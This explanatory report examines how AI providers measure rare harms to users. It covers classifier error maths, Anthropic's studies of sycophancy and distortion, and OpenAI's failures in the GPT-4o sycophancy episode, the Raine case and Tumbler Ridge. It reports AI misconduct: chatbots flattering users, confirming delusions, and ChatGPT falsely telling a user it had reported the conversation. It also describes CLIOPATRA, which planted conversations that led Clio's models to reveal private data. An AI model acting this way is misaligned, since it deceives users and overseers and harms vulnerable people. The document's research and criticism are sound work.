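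*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) provides a more direct test by attacking a local copy of Clio. The researchers added conversations designed to manipulate Clio's models into revealing an artificial patient's disease. With Claude models and a sample of 1,000 other conversations, an attacker who knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom could identify the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% by informed guessing. The attack was much less effective in larger samples, but with 100,000 conversations it still exposed about 2% of patients when the attacker knew five symptoms. Across four families of models, the auditor flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed a disease.

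Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. An attacker would not know when a study was collecting data, and the planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling and pass human review. The company also gave its published clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who could not identify any users in two weeks. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know more about a study's design, and that publishing the results gives attackers more reason to try. Nobody has demonstrated the attack on Anthropic's live system, so the immediate risk to users is probably small, but the experiment is a good reason not to rely on the auditor.

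Google's Urania system offers a stronger kind of protection called differential privacy. It adds random variation to limit how much including or removing any one conversation can change the probability of a given result. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google used Urania to study requests to its image generator. Annamalai and colleagues found that Urania generally resisted their attack better than Clio, depending on how strict its settings were, but it also lost useful detail. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because if no single conversation can noticeably affect the results, a harm that appears in only one conversation can't show up in them.

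## How accurately can usage data measure rare or gradual harm?

A provider that can classify conversations can estimate a problem's prevalence, meaning the share of users, conversations or messages that actually have it. These estimates are least reliable for some of the most serious harms. Suicidal crises are so rare in any one week that even a classifier with a low error rate can flag more false cases than real ones, and growing dependence on a chatbot may not show in any single conversation.

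### OpenAI's estimates for a single week

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The table gives its estimates for ChatGPT.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
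| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. Some users show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

A weekly figure isn't enough to work out how many people show a sign over a year. If 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal intent each week, the yearly share would be 0.15% with the same users every week, but 52 times as high, or 7.8%, with different users every week. A small group in lasting trouble would need a different response from a much larger group in brief crises.

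OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the results. It expected the estimates to change as its methods improved and said later figures might not be directly comparable. The announcement doesn't give error rates for the classifiers used, so outsiders can't check the estimates.

It reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' replies to people in serious distress, and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. This doesn't show how often they would agree that a user was suicidal or psychotic. Agreement about users' conditions matters for estimating prevalence, because a provider can test a classifier only against somebody's judgement of which cases are real.

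OpenAI's test scores don't measure how often users get bad replies either. Its updated model gave acceptable replies in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. But OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to go wrong, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic. We therefore can't apply the remaining 9% to the 1.2 million users and conclude that 108,000 people get a bad reply each week.

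### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a classifier looks for signs of suicidal intent among a million users, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, show such signs. The classifier has a recall of 90%, so it flags 1,350 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of its 11,335 flags are therefore correct. These error rates are illustrative.

A precision of 12% may be acceptable if a flag only triggers an offer of help. Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on Claude.ai that displays a banner with helplines and other support. Anthropic designed it to flag fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. Showing the banner to a novelist does little harm, but counting every flag as a person at risk would wrongly include the novelist.

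In the example, 1.13% of users get a flag, more than seven times the true figure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the direction of this error depends on how common the problem is. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the flag rate is too high for problems that affect fewer than about 9% of users and too low for more common ones.

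### Correcting the flag rate

A provider that knows its classifier's error rates can work backwards to the true prevalence. The flag rate has two parts, the real cases that the classifier catches and the other users it flags by mistake:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Rearranging this gives a correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges:

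true prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (1.1335% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which gives the correct answer of 0.15%. But the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-positive rate causes a large error in the result. The table shows what happens when the provider assumes a false-positive rate of 1% but the actual rate is slightly different. The true prevalence is 0.15% in every row.

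| Actual false-positive rate | Flags per million users | Provider's estimate of prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | about 9,300 | −0.07% |
| 0.9% | about 10,300 | 0.04% |
| 1.0% | about 11,300 | 0.15% |
| 1.1% | about 12,300 | 0.26% |

The top row gives a prevalence below zero, which is impossible, so the provider would know that something was wrong. The estimate of 0.26% looks plausible, but for a service with 800 million weekly users it would overstate the number of affected people by about 900,000. A mistake about recall matters much less here. If the classifier caught 80% of cases and the provider assumed 90%, the estimate would be 0.13%.

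To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, a provider would have to check the classifier on about 38,000 users who show no such signs. Those users must resemble the provider's real users, because a classifier may do well on cheerful test messages and then wrongly flag nurses, songwriters and grieving relatives. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* recommends choosing the test cases by the same random process as the main sample, with the same weights.

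Reviewers could correct for false positives with less work by reading a random 1,000 of the flagged cases and counting how many are real, which would be about 119 in this example. Multiplying the flag rate by the share that are real, then dividing by the recall, gives a prevalence of 0.15%. With 1,000 cases, chance alone would usually keep the estimate between about 0.12% and 0.18%. However, the reviewers would have to read some very private conversations and agree on which cases are real.

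This method still requires the provider to know the classifier's recall, and measuring recall means finding cases the classifier missed. In the example, the classifier missed 150 people among nearly 989,000 unflagged users. Reviewers who picked unflagged users at random would have to check about 6,600, on average, to find one missed case.

A classifier with poor recall can make a problem seem absent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that monitored customer transactions handled by AI agents, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, so there was no signal to correct. A provider that reports almost no cases of a harm may therefore have a safe product or a classifier that misses most cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that low recall also makes the correction less stable,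 because its denominator becomes small. At a recall of 20%, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate by about 0.5 percentage points, more than three times the prevalence in the example.

Providers can measure changes more reliably than levels. If the false-positive rate stays the same between two months, it cancels out when the provider subtracts one month's flag rate from the other's. This helps with newer figures from Anthropic, which sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people wanted personal guidance. A classifier found sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage from the study quoted in Willison (2026).

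Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. The improvement is probably real even if the 25% figure is too high or too low, unless the newer model's style changes how often the classifier makes mistakes. These figures describe Claude's replies, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress.

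### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how an assistant might harm its own users. It covers about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looks for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs (reality distortion), judgements that aren't really their own (value judgement distortion) or actions they may regret (action distortion).

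A woman might ask Claude whether her boyfriend's late replies mean that he is manipulating her. If Claude tells her that they definitely do, it may distort her view of reality. If she asks Claude to decide whether he is a good person and accepts its verdict, that verdict may replace her own values. If Claude writes a breakup message and she sends it unchanged, she may have done something she didn't really want to do.

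The researchers analysed the conversations with Clio. A small model first removed conversations that had little to do with these risks, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. The approximate rates below are shares of all 1.5 million conversations. The moderate rates come from a chart that Anthropic published with its summary of the study.

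| Potential distortion | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusional belief | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | The user relies on Claude for moral judgements in general | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Rates vary widely by topic, which the averages don't show. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software accounted for roughly 40% of conversations, so a provider with fewer programmers among its customers could report a much higher overall rate even if its model behaved the same way.

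Sharma and colleagues compared Opus 4.5's ratings with those of one person, who labelled 50 conversations on the three kinds of distortion and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to Claude. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time, which is good agreement on a subjective question. But the headline rates depend on the boundary between "moderate" and "severe", and a conversation that the person rated "moderate" and Opus 4.5 rated "severe" still counts as within one level.

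Fifty conversations are also far too few to test the false-positive rate. The severe rate for reality distortion corresponds to about 1,100 conversations, or 1% of those that remained after screening. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated 1% of the remaining conversations as severe, its mistakes could account for the entire figure. Even if it made no such mistakes on 50 ordinary conversations, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

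The real rate is very unlikely to be zero, because some of the severe cases described are alarming. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that users were under surveillance, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The screening also missed some cases. When the researchers ran the full analysis on 5,000 unscreened conversations, they found that the screening model would have discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They warn against treating their rates as precise, and the rates are probably reliable only to an order of magnitude at best.

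### The difference between potential and actual harm

These rates measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her illness. A doctor could abuse that position, but most don't. Similarly, a user may ignore what Claude says, discuss it with a friend, or have been right about her boyfriend already. The transcript rarely shows what she believed beforehand or what she did afterwards.

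The researchers calculate that if a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day had the same rate as Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for reality distortion. The number of people harmed could be much smaller, because a risky conversation may not lead to harm and the same person could have many of them.

To find signs that harm had occurred, the researchers searched the moderate and severe cases for users who said they had acted on a false belief or regretted something they had done on Claude's advice. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later told Claude things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of actual value judgement distortion, but someone whose values have gradually shifted may not notice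 the change or mention it to Claude.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a decision won't reopen the conversation to say so. This reasoning is convincing if the classifiers rarely raise false alarms, but the researchers could test that on only a handful of real examples. Their statistical range for actual reality distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, looks precise because the sample was huge. It accounts for chance in which conversations were sampled but not for mistakes in the ratings.

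### A rising trend with several possible causes

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, but it keeps those that users have rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down for longer. To find out whether the problem was growing, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

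People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and their reasons for rating can change. Suppose users rate 100 conversations in a month, of which 5 involve a potential distortion and 50 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model reduces those complaints to 10 and the other ratings stay the same, the share of rated conversations involving a potential distortion rises from 5% to 8.3% (5 of 60), even though the number of these conversations hasn't changed.

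The researchers found that the growing share of conversations about high-risk topics couldn't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. They couldn't tell whether more vulnerable people had begun to give feedback or whether users had become more willing to discuss their problems. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the new models may have contributed. But it continued for several months, and a release alone should have caused a more sudden change.

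The trend is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence that Claude became more harmful. Anthropic could learn more by running the same classifiers on a random sample of all conversations every month and saving only the totals rather than the conversations.

### Why users' ratings are a poor warning

User ratings are an easy way to look for harm, but they may miss it because people may not give a thumbs down to a conversation that was bad for them. Sharma and colleagues found that users were more likely than average to give a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This was true of all three kinds of distortion.

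Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, presumably because many of them said they regretted it. But users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them gave more thumbs up than average. Someone who thinks Claude has helped her uncover a conspiracy has no reason to complain. Ratings can therefore reveal some harms that users recognise, often after the damage is done, but not harms that consist of a mistaken belief.

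Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the parts that carried no risk. The researchers also couldn't see how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. But if people had generally disliked these conversations, the ratings would probably have shown it.

As a signal, a user's mood has the same weakness. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that people who came to Claude for emotional support or advice usually sounded more positive as the conversation went on, and took this as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. That may be true for most users, but a user might also sound more positive after Claude confirms a false belief.

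The problem becomes more serious if a provider trains its models to earn approval. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the preference models that Anthropic uses in training to score possible replies so that Claude can learn to give better ones. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited harmful deference, generated several replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as likely as the average reply to encourage the user to defer to Claude. This result is better than the raw ratings might suggest, but the preference model still did little to discourage the behaviour.

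### Harm that builds over months

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately. With that kind of data, a provider can't distinguish 300 people who each ask Claude once whether to send a text message from one person who asks 300 times in six months. A single request would probably count as mild at most. Such requests are worrying only when the same person keeps making them, which a provider can't detect without linking that person's conversations.

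The junior recruiters seemed to be losing the ability to judge candidates for themselves, but each of their requests for a summary looks like ordinary office work. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time. It suggests studying the same users over longer periods.

Even a complete history would not show whether the assistant had caused a change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that signs of emotional dependence tend to accompany heavy use. The chatbot may make people dependent, or people who are already struggling may use it more. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to measure how people are doing outside the chat, preferably more than once, and compare them with similar people who use the assistant less or not at all.

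Several studies have followed people for weeks or months, with mixed results. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a four-week study in which the heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. Participants largely chose how much to use it, so the result doesn't show whether the heavy use or these problems came first.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment that avoided this problem. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games daily for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials of talking to AI, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for wellbeing.

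The word-game experiment is reassuring about the average user but can't rule out rare harm. With about 90 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a fairly large average effect, of around 0.4 standard deviations. If a chatbot seriously harmed 0.15% of its users, a group of 90 would most likely include none of them. Three weeks may also be too short for dependence to develop.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period. Its researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. They concluded that people who kept using chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing, partly because they spent less time with other people. Only 439 users (37%) answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted their results for this, but that can't fully make up for not knowing how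 the other 743 were doing. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to use or avoid a chatbot, so other differences between the users may explain part of the result.

Researchers can also test for an effect by asking people to stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who gave up AI became less lonely compared with a control group. The benefit was greater for those who had had a ChatGPT account longer, but the time they usually spent with AI each day made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that AI may become more embedded in people's routines over the years. Early adopters may also differ from other people in other ways, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a provider that looks for dependence only among its heaviest daily users could miss it in long-term users who spend less time with AI each day.

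A study large enough to detect rare harm would probably need a provider's help. Suppose 0.15% of people would have a crisis over six months without an assistant, and using one doubled that to 0.3%. Researchers would need about 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Providers have more than enough users for this, but they would need users' permission to link their conversations to regular surveys about their lives, and would have to persuade thousands of users to give up the assistant for six months.

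## When have providers missed a warning, or seen it and not acted?

A provider can have plenty of data and still miss a harm because none of its tests measure it, or it can see a warning and decide not to act. The best-documented examples of both involve OpenAI, which has a very large number of users and has published accounts of some of its mistakes. Other providers may have had similar failures that never became public.

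### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

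The fault came from training, in which OpenAI has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers on qualities such as correctness and safety, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

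Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it, judging by their ratings and usage. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

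An A/B test of this kind was very unlikely to catch the problem, because users tend to approve of such replies, as Sharma and colleagues later found with Claude. Suppose users give a thumbs up to 80% of the old version's replies and 84% of the new version's, but the new version also encourages one user in 1,000 to do something dangerous. The new version would still win the test, and that user may well have given it a thumbs up. OpenAI later described its decision to trust the numbers over its testers' impressions as "the wrong call".

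Users exposed the fault within days by sharing the model's replies. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* mentions that ChatGPT praised one user's business idea, and Willison (2025) heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. OpenAI was also monitoring usage and feedback, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

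OpenAI withdrew the more flattering version of ChatGPT five days after first releasing it, while Michigan took 22 months to stop MiDAS. But the fault in ChatGPT was unusually easy to see, because everyone got the new personality at almost the same time and could compare it with the previous week's. If ChatGPT had become slightly more flattering every month, users might have got used to it. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an estimate of how many people followed bad advice during those five days.

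OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, offer some new models to volunteers first, and announce even minor updates. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even if the A/B tests looked good. This last change is probably the most useful, because a tester who feels that something is off may notice a fault that nobody has written a test for, while a sycophancy test will catch only sycophancy.

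### What OpenAI was looking for after release

The company's monitoring had a similar gap. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so OpenAI did not see how many conversations were disturbing.

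Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a delusional spiral with ChatGPT and escaped it with help from Google's Gemini (Fortune, 2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the whole exchange and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had reported the conversation to OpenAI. Users who believe this have less reason to file a report themselves.

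In a sample of 200 messages from the exchange, Adler also found that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. It is unclear whether OpenAI was running classifiers for this behaviour at the time. At those rates, even a fairly inaccurate classifier would have flagged the conversation many times.

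### The flags in Adam Raine's conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents learned what he had told it when they searched his devices after his death, and they sued OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI's software detected the danger, which distinguishes their case from the sycophancy episode.

The family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that a moderation system scored every message and image for the probability that it involved self-harm, and that it flagged 377 messages. It scored 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet an image showing preparations for suicide, which Adam uploaded hours before he died, scored 0%. The family alleges that OpenAI never stopped a conversation,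 although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text.

If these figures are right, a provider that checked each item separately could easily have misjudged the risk. A 90% threshold would have missed more than nine in ten of the flagged messages, and no threshold would have caught the final image. A weekly count of flags, though, would have shown a rise of roughly sevenfold or more. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's software could also analyse whole conversations, and that this "would have revealed" textbook warning signs. Their wording suggests that nobody had run that analysis on Adam's conversations.

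The complaint also quotes OpenAI's claim that its moderation system can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. We can learn little from this figure if accuracy means the share of all messages labeled correctly. OpenAI later estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a system that never flagged anything would label about 99.95% of messages correctly.

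OpenAI argued in a court filing that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that he had shown for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's account, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats, but it doesn't discuss the flags.

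Both sides could be right about the number of messages and still disagree about what caused Adam's death. A hundred referrals to a crisis line show that ChatGPT recognised the subject, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI's systems had no warning. The referrals don't show whether contact from a person would have saved him. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but this is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI was describing an update it released two weeks after he died.

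OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges in general terms that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. The post describes human review only for users who may be planning to harm others. For people at risk of suicide, it describes automatic measures, such as blocking unsafe replies and giving a crisis line number.

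In 2026 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT short safety summaries of a user's earlier conversations so it could recognise a risk that had built up over time. OpenAI reported that the summaries improved its measure of safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in harm-to-others cases. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors. The tests measured ChatGPT's replies and did not cover whether anyone else learned of the danger.

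### Accounts flagged before an attack

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a secondary school before dying by suicide. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June, and the company had banned it.

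OpenAI confirmed this and said it had considered telling the police. It decided not to because its rules required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had not identified credible or imminent planning (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

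The Wall Street Journal reported other details. About a dozen employees knew of the conversations, which involved violent scenarios over several days, according to Radio Big Boy's *OpenAI Didn't Contact Police About Mass Shooter's Chatbot Conversations* (2026). The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* repeats the report that some of them raised the alarm.

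The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reported that OpenAI later found a second account. A ban can make a dangerous person harder to monitor, because it cuts the link between their earlier messages and what they write next on a new account or another company's chatbot.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. OpenAI had also changed its rules and said it would have passed the messages to the police under the new ones, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).

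That claim is hard to assess because OpenAI made it after it knew what had happened. In June 2025 its staff saw one disturbing account among many. To judge either rule, an outsider would need to know how many other users OpenAI had banned for violent content and how many of them later hurt anyone. The new rule looks like an obvious improvement if it would have referred this account and 20 others, but if it would have referred 20,000 others, the police might not have reached this one in time.

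The argument within OpenAI continued after the rule change. In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that employees were raising alarms about the company's failures to report violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026).

OpenAI has taken a different position on the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman suing the company alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI can't as easily argue that nobody at the company had seen a warning.

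### From an automatic flag to a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April 2026, describes how the company handles possible violence:

1. Classifiers and other software scan users' messages and behaviour for signs of danger.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation, the surrounding messages and any relevant history. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation of OpenAI's rules or pass the case on.
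3. If the user has committed a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to block new ones. The user can appeal.
4. When there are signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
5. If the risk to others seems imminent and credible, OpenAI notifies the police.

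A real threat can be missed or not passed on at any stage. Suppose the software flags 90% of the users who are planning an attack, reviewers recognise 70% of those, and investigators refer half of the users the reviewers recognised to the police. The police then hear about only 32% of the users planning an attack, even though each stage passes on at least half of the cases it receives. OpenAI's description of these stages doesn't include figures for them.

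Read strictly, the word "imminent" in the last test would exclude nearly anyone whose attack is eight months away. OpenAI now describes its criteria as flexible, because a user may pose a credible threat without discussing the target, the means and the timing. It does sometimes make referrals. A ZURB newsletter mentions a report that OpenAI told the FBI about a Goldman Sachs analyst's alleged threats in ChatGPT.

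OpenAI handles suicide risk differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That autumn it introduced parental controls. OpenAI may alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if both its software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The alert contains only what the parent needs to know to help, not the conversation itself.

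ChatGPT's alerts to parents appear to be rare even when someone tries to trigger them. The nonprofit Common Sense Media got only two alerts from 450 test prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and defended how it links accounts. We can't treat 2 in 450 as the system's recall, because not every prompt necessarily called for an alert. But *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports that the failures included tests of the suicide safeguards, where a missed alert could matter most.

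### How many people can read the flags?

In 2025 OpenAI described the people who review possible violence only as "a small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* portrays a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

OpenAI's 2025 estimates imply that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each person could review 240 in a 40-hour week. OpenAI would therefore need about 5,000 reviewers to look at every real case once, and several times as many if most flags were false, which can easily happen when a problem is this rare. It could hire that many people, but it would still have to decide which cases to review first. With a smaller team, it has to set its flagging thresholds partly according to how many cases the reviewers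 can read.

OpenAI already pays many more people to read conversations for another reason, to improve its model. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that the company is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the replies. The aims include making the model less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

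Project Lily can't replace safety review because its contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details before they receive the text. A contractor who reads a message from someone in danger has no name to report. Contractors might notice that ChatGPT handles despair badly, and their ratings could improve its replies to everyone. Safety reviewers need to know which account they are looking at, so their work affects far fewer people but intrudes more on each person's privacy.

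Users may not know about either kind of review. One person who works with the prompts told Cox they didn't think users imagined a contractor analysing their conversations. OpenAI admits that some sensitive details get past its filters. Europe's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data has the duty to tell users (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

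### Should a provider warn anyone?

Many US states require therapists to warn or protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, following a 1976 ruling by California's Supreme Court. According to AI Law Wiki, chatbot providers have no equally clear obligation. Such an obligation would most benefit potential victims, who never agreed to the chatbot's terms and cannot see the conversation.

A duty to warn is easiest to defend once someone at the company has read the messages and thinks an attack is possible. By then the company has intruded on the user's privacy, and the reviewer has ruled out many false alarms. The main remaining risk is that the police may visit someone who was writing a novel or venting anger. Such a visit can be frightening, and occasionally dangerous, but most people would probably accept that risk when there is a credible threat to a school.

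Whether a provider should alert someone is much harder to decide when users are a danger only to themselves. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Only the provider could have alerted anyone. But if she had known that ChatGPT might alert someone, she might not have told it either, and she would have missed any encouragement it gave her to seek help.

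Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert quoted in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, thinks that AI lacks the understanding to recognise distress and respond properly, and that human moderation raises privacy concerns. Better classifiers would help with the first problem but wouldn't remove the privacy concerns.

How many people would stop confiding in a chatbot is partly a factual question that providers could investigate. For example, OpenAI could compare how often users mentioned suicidal thoughts before and after it announced parental alerts, and look separately at teenagers with linked accounts. A large fall only among those teenagers would support, but not prove, the argument that alerts deter people from seeking help, since some of them might have turned to a parent or friend instead.

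Letting users decide in advance avoids part of the conflict. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user seemed to need support. A phone call from a friend is much less intrusive than a police visit, so a provider could reasonably accept more false alarms. But the people most at risk may never choose a contact, just as many parents will never link their accounts.

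American courts may impose duties on providers before lawmakers do. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that private plaintiffs brought five more cases around the same time. The states make a range of claims, many of which resemble those that Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media.

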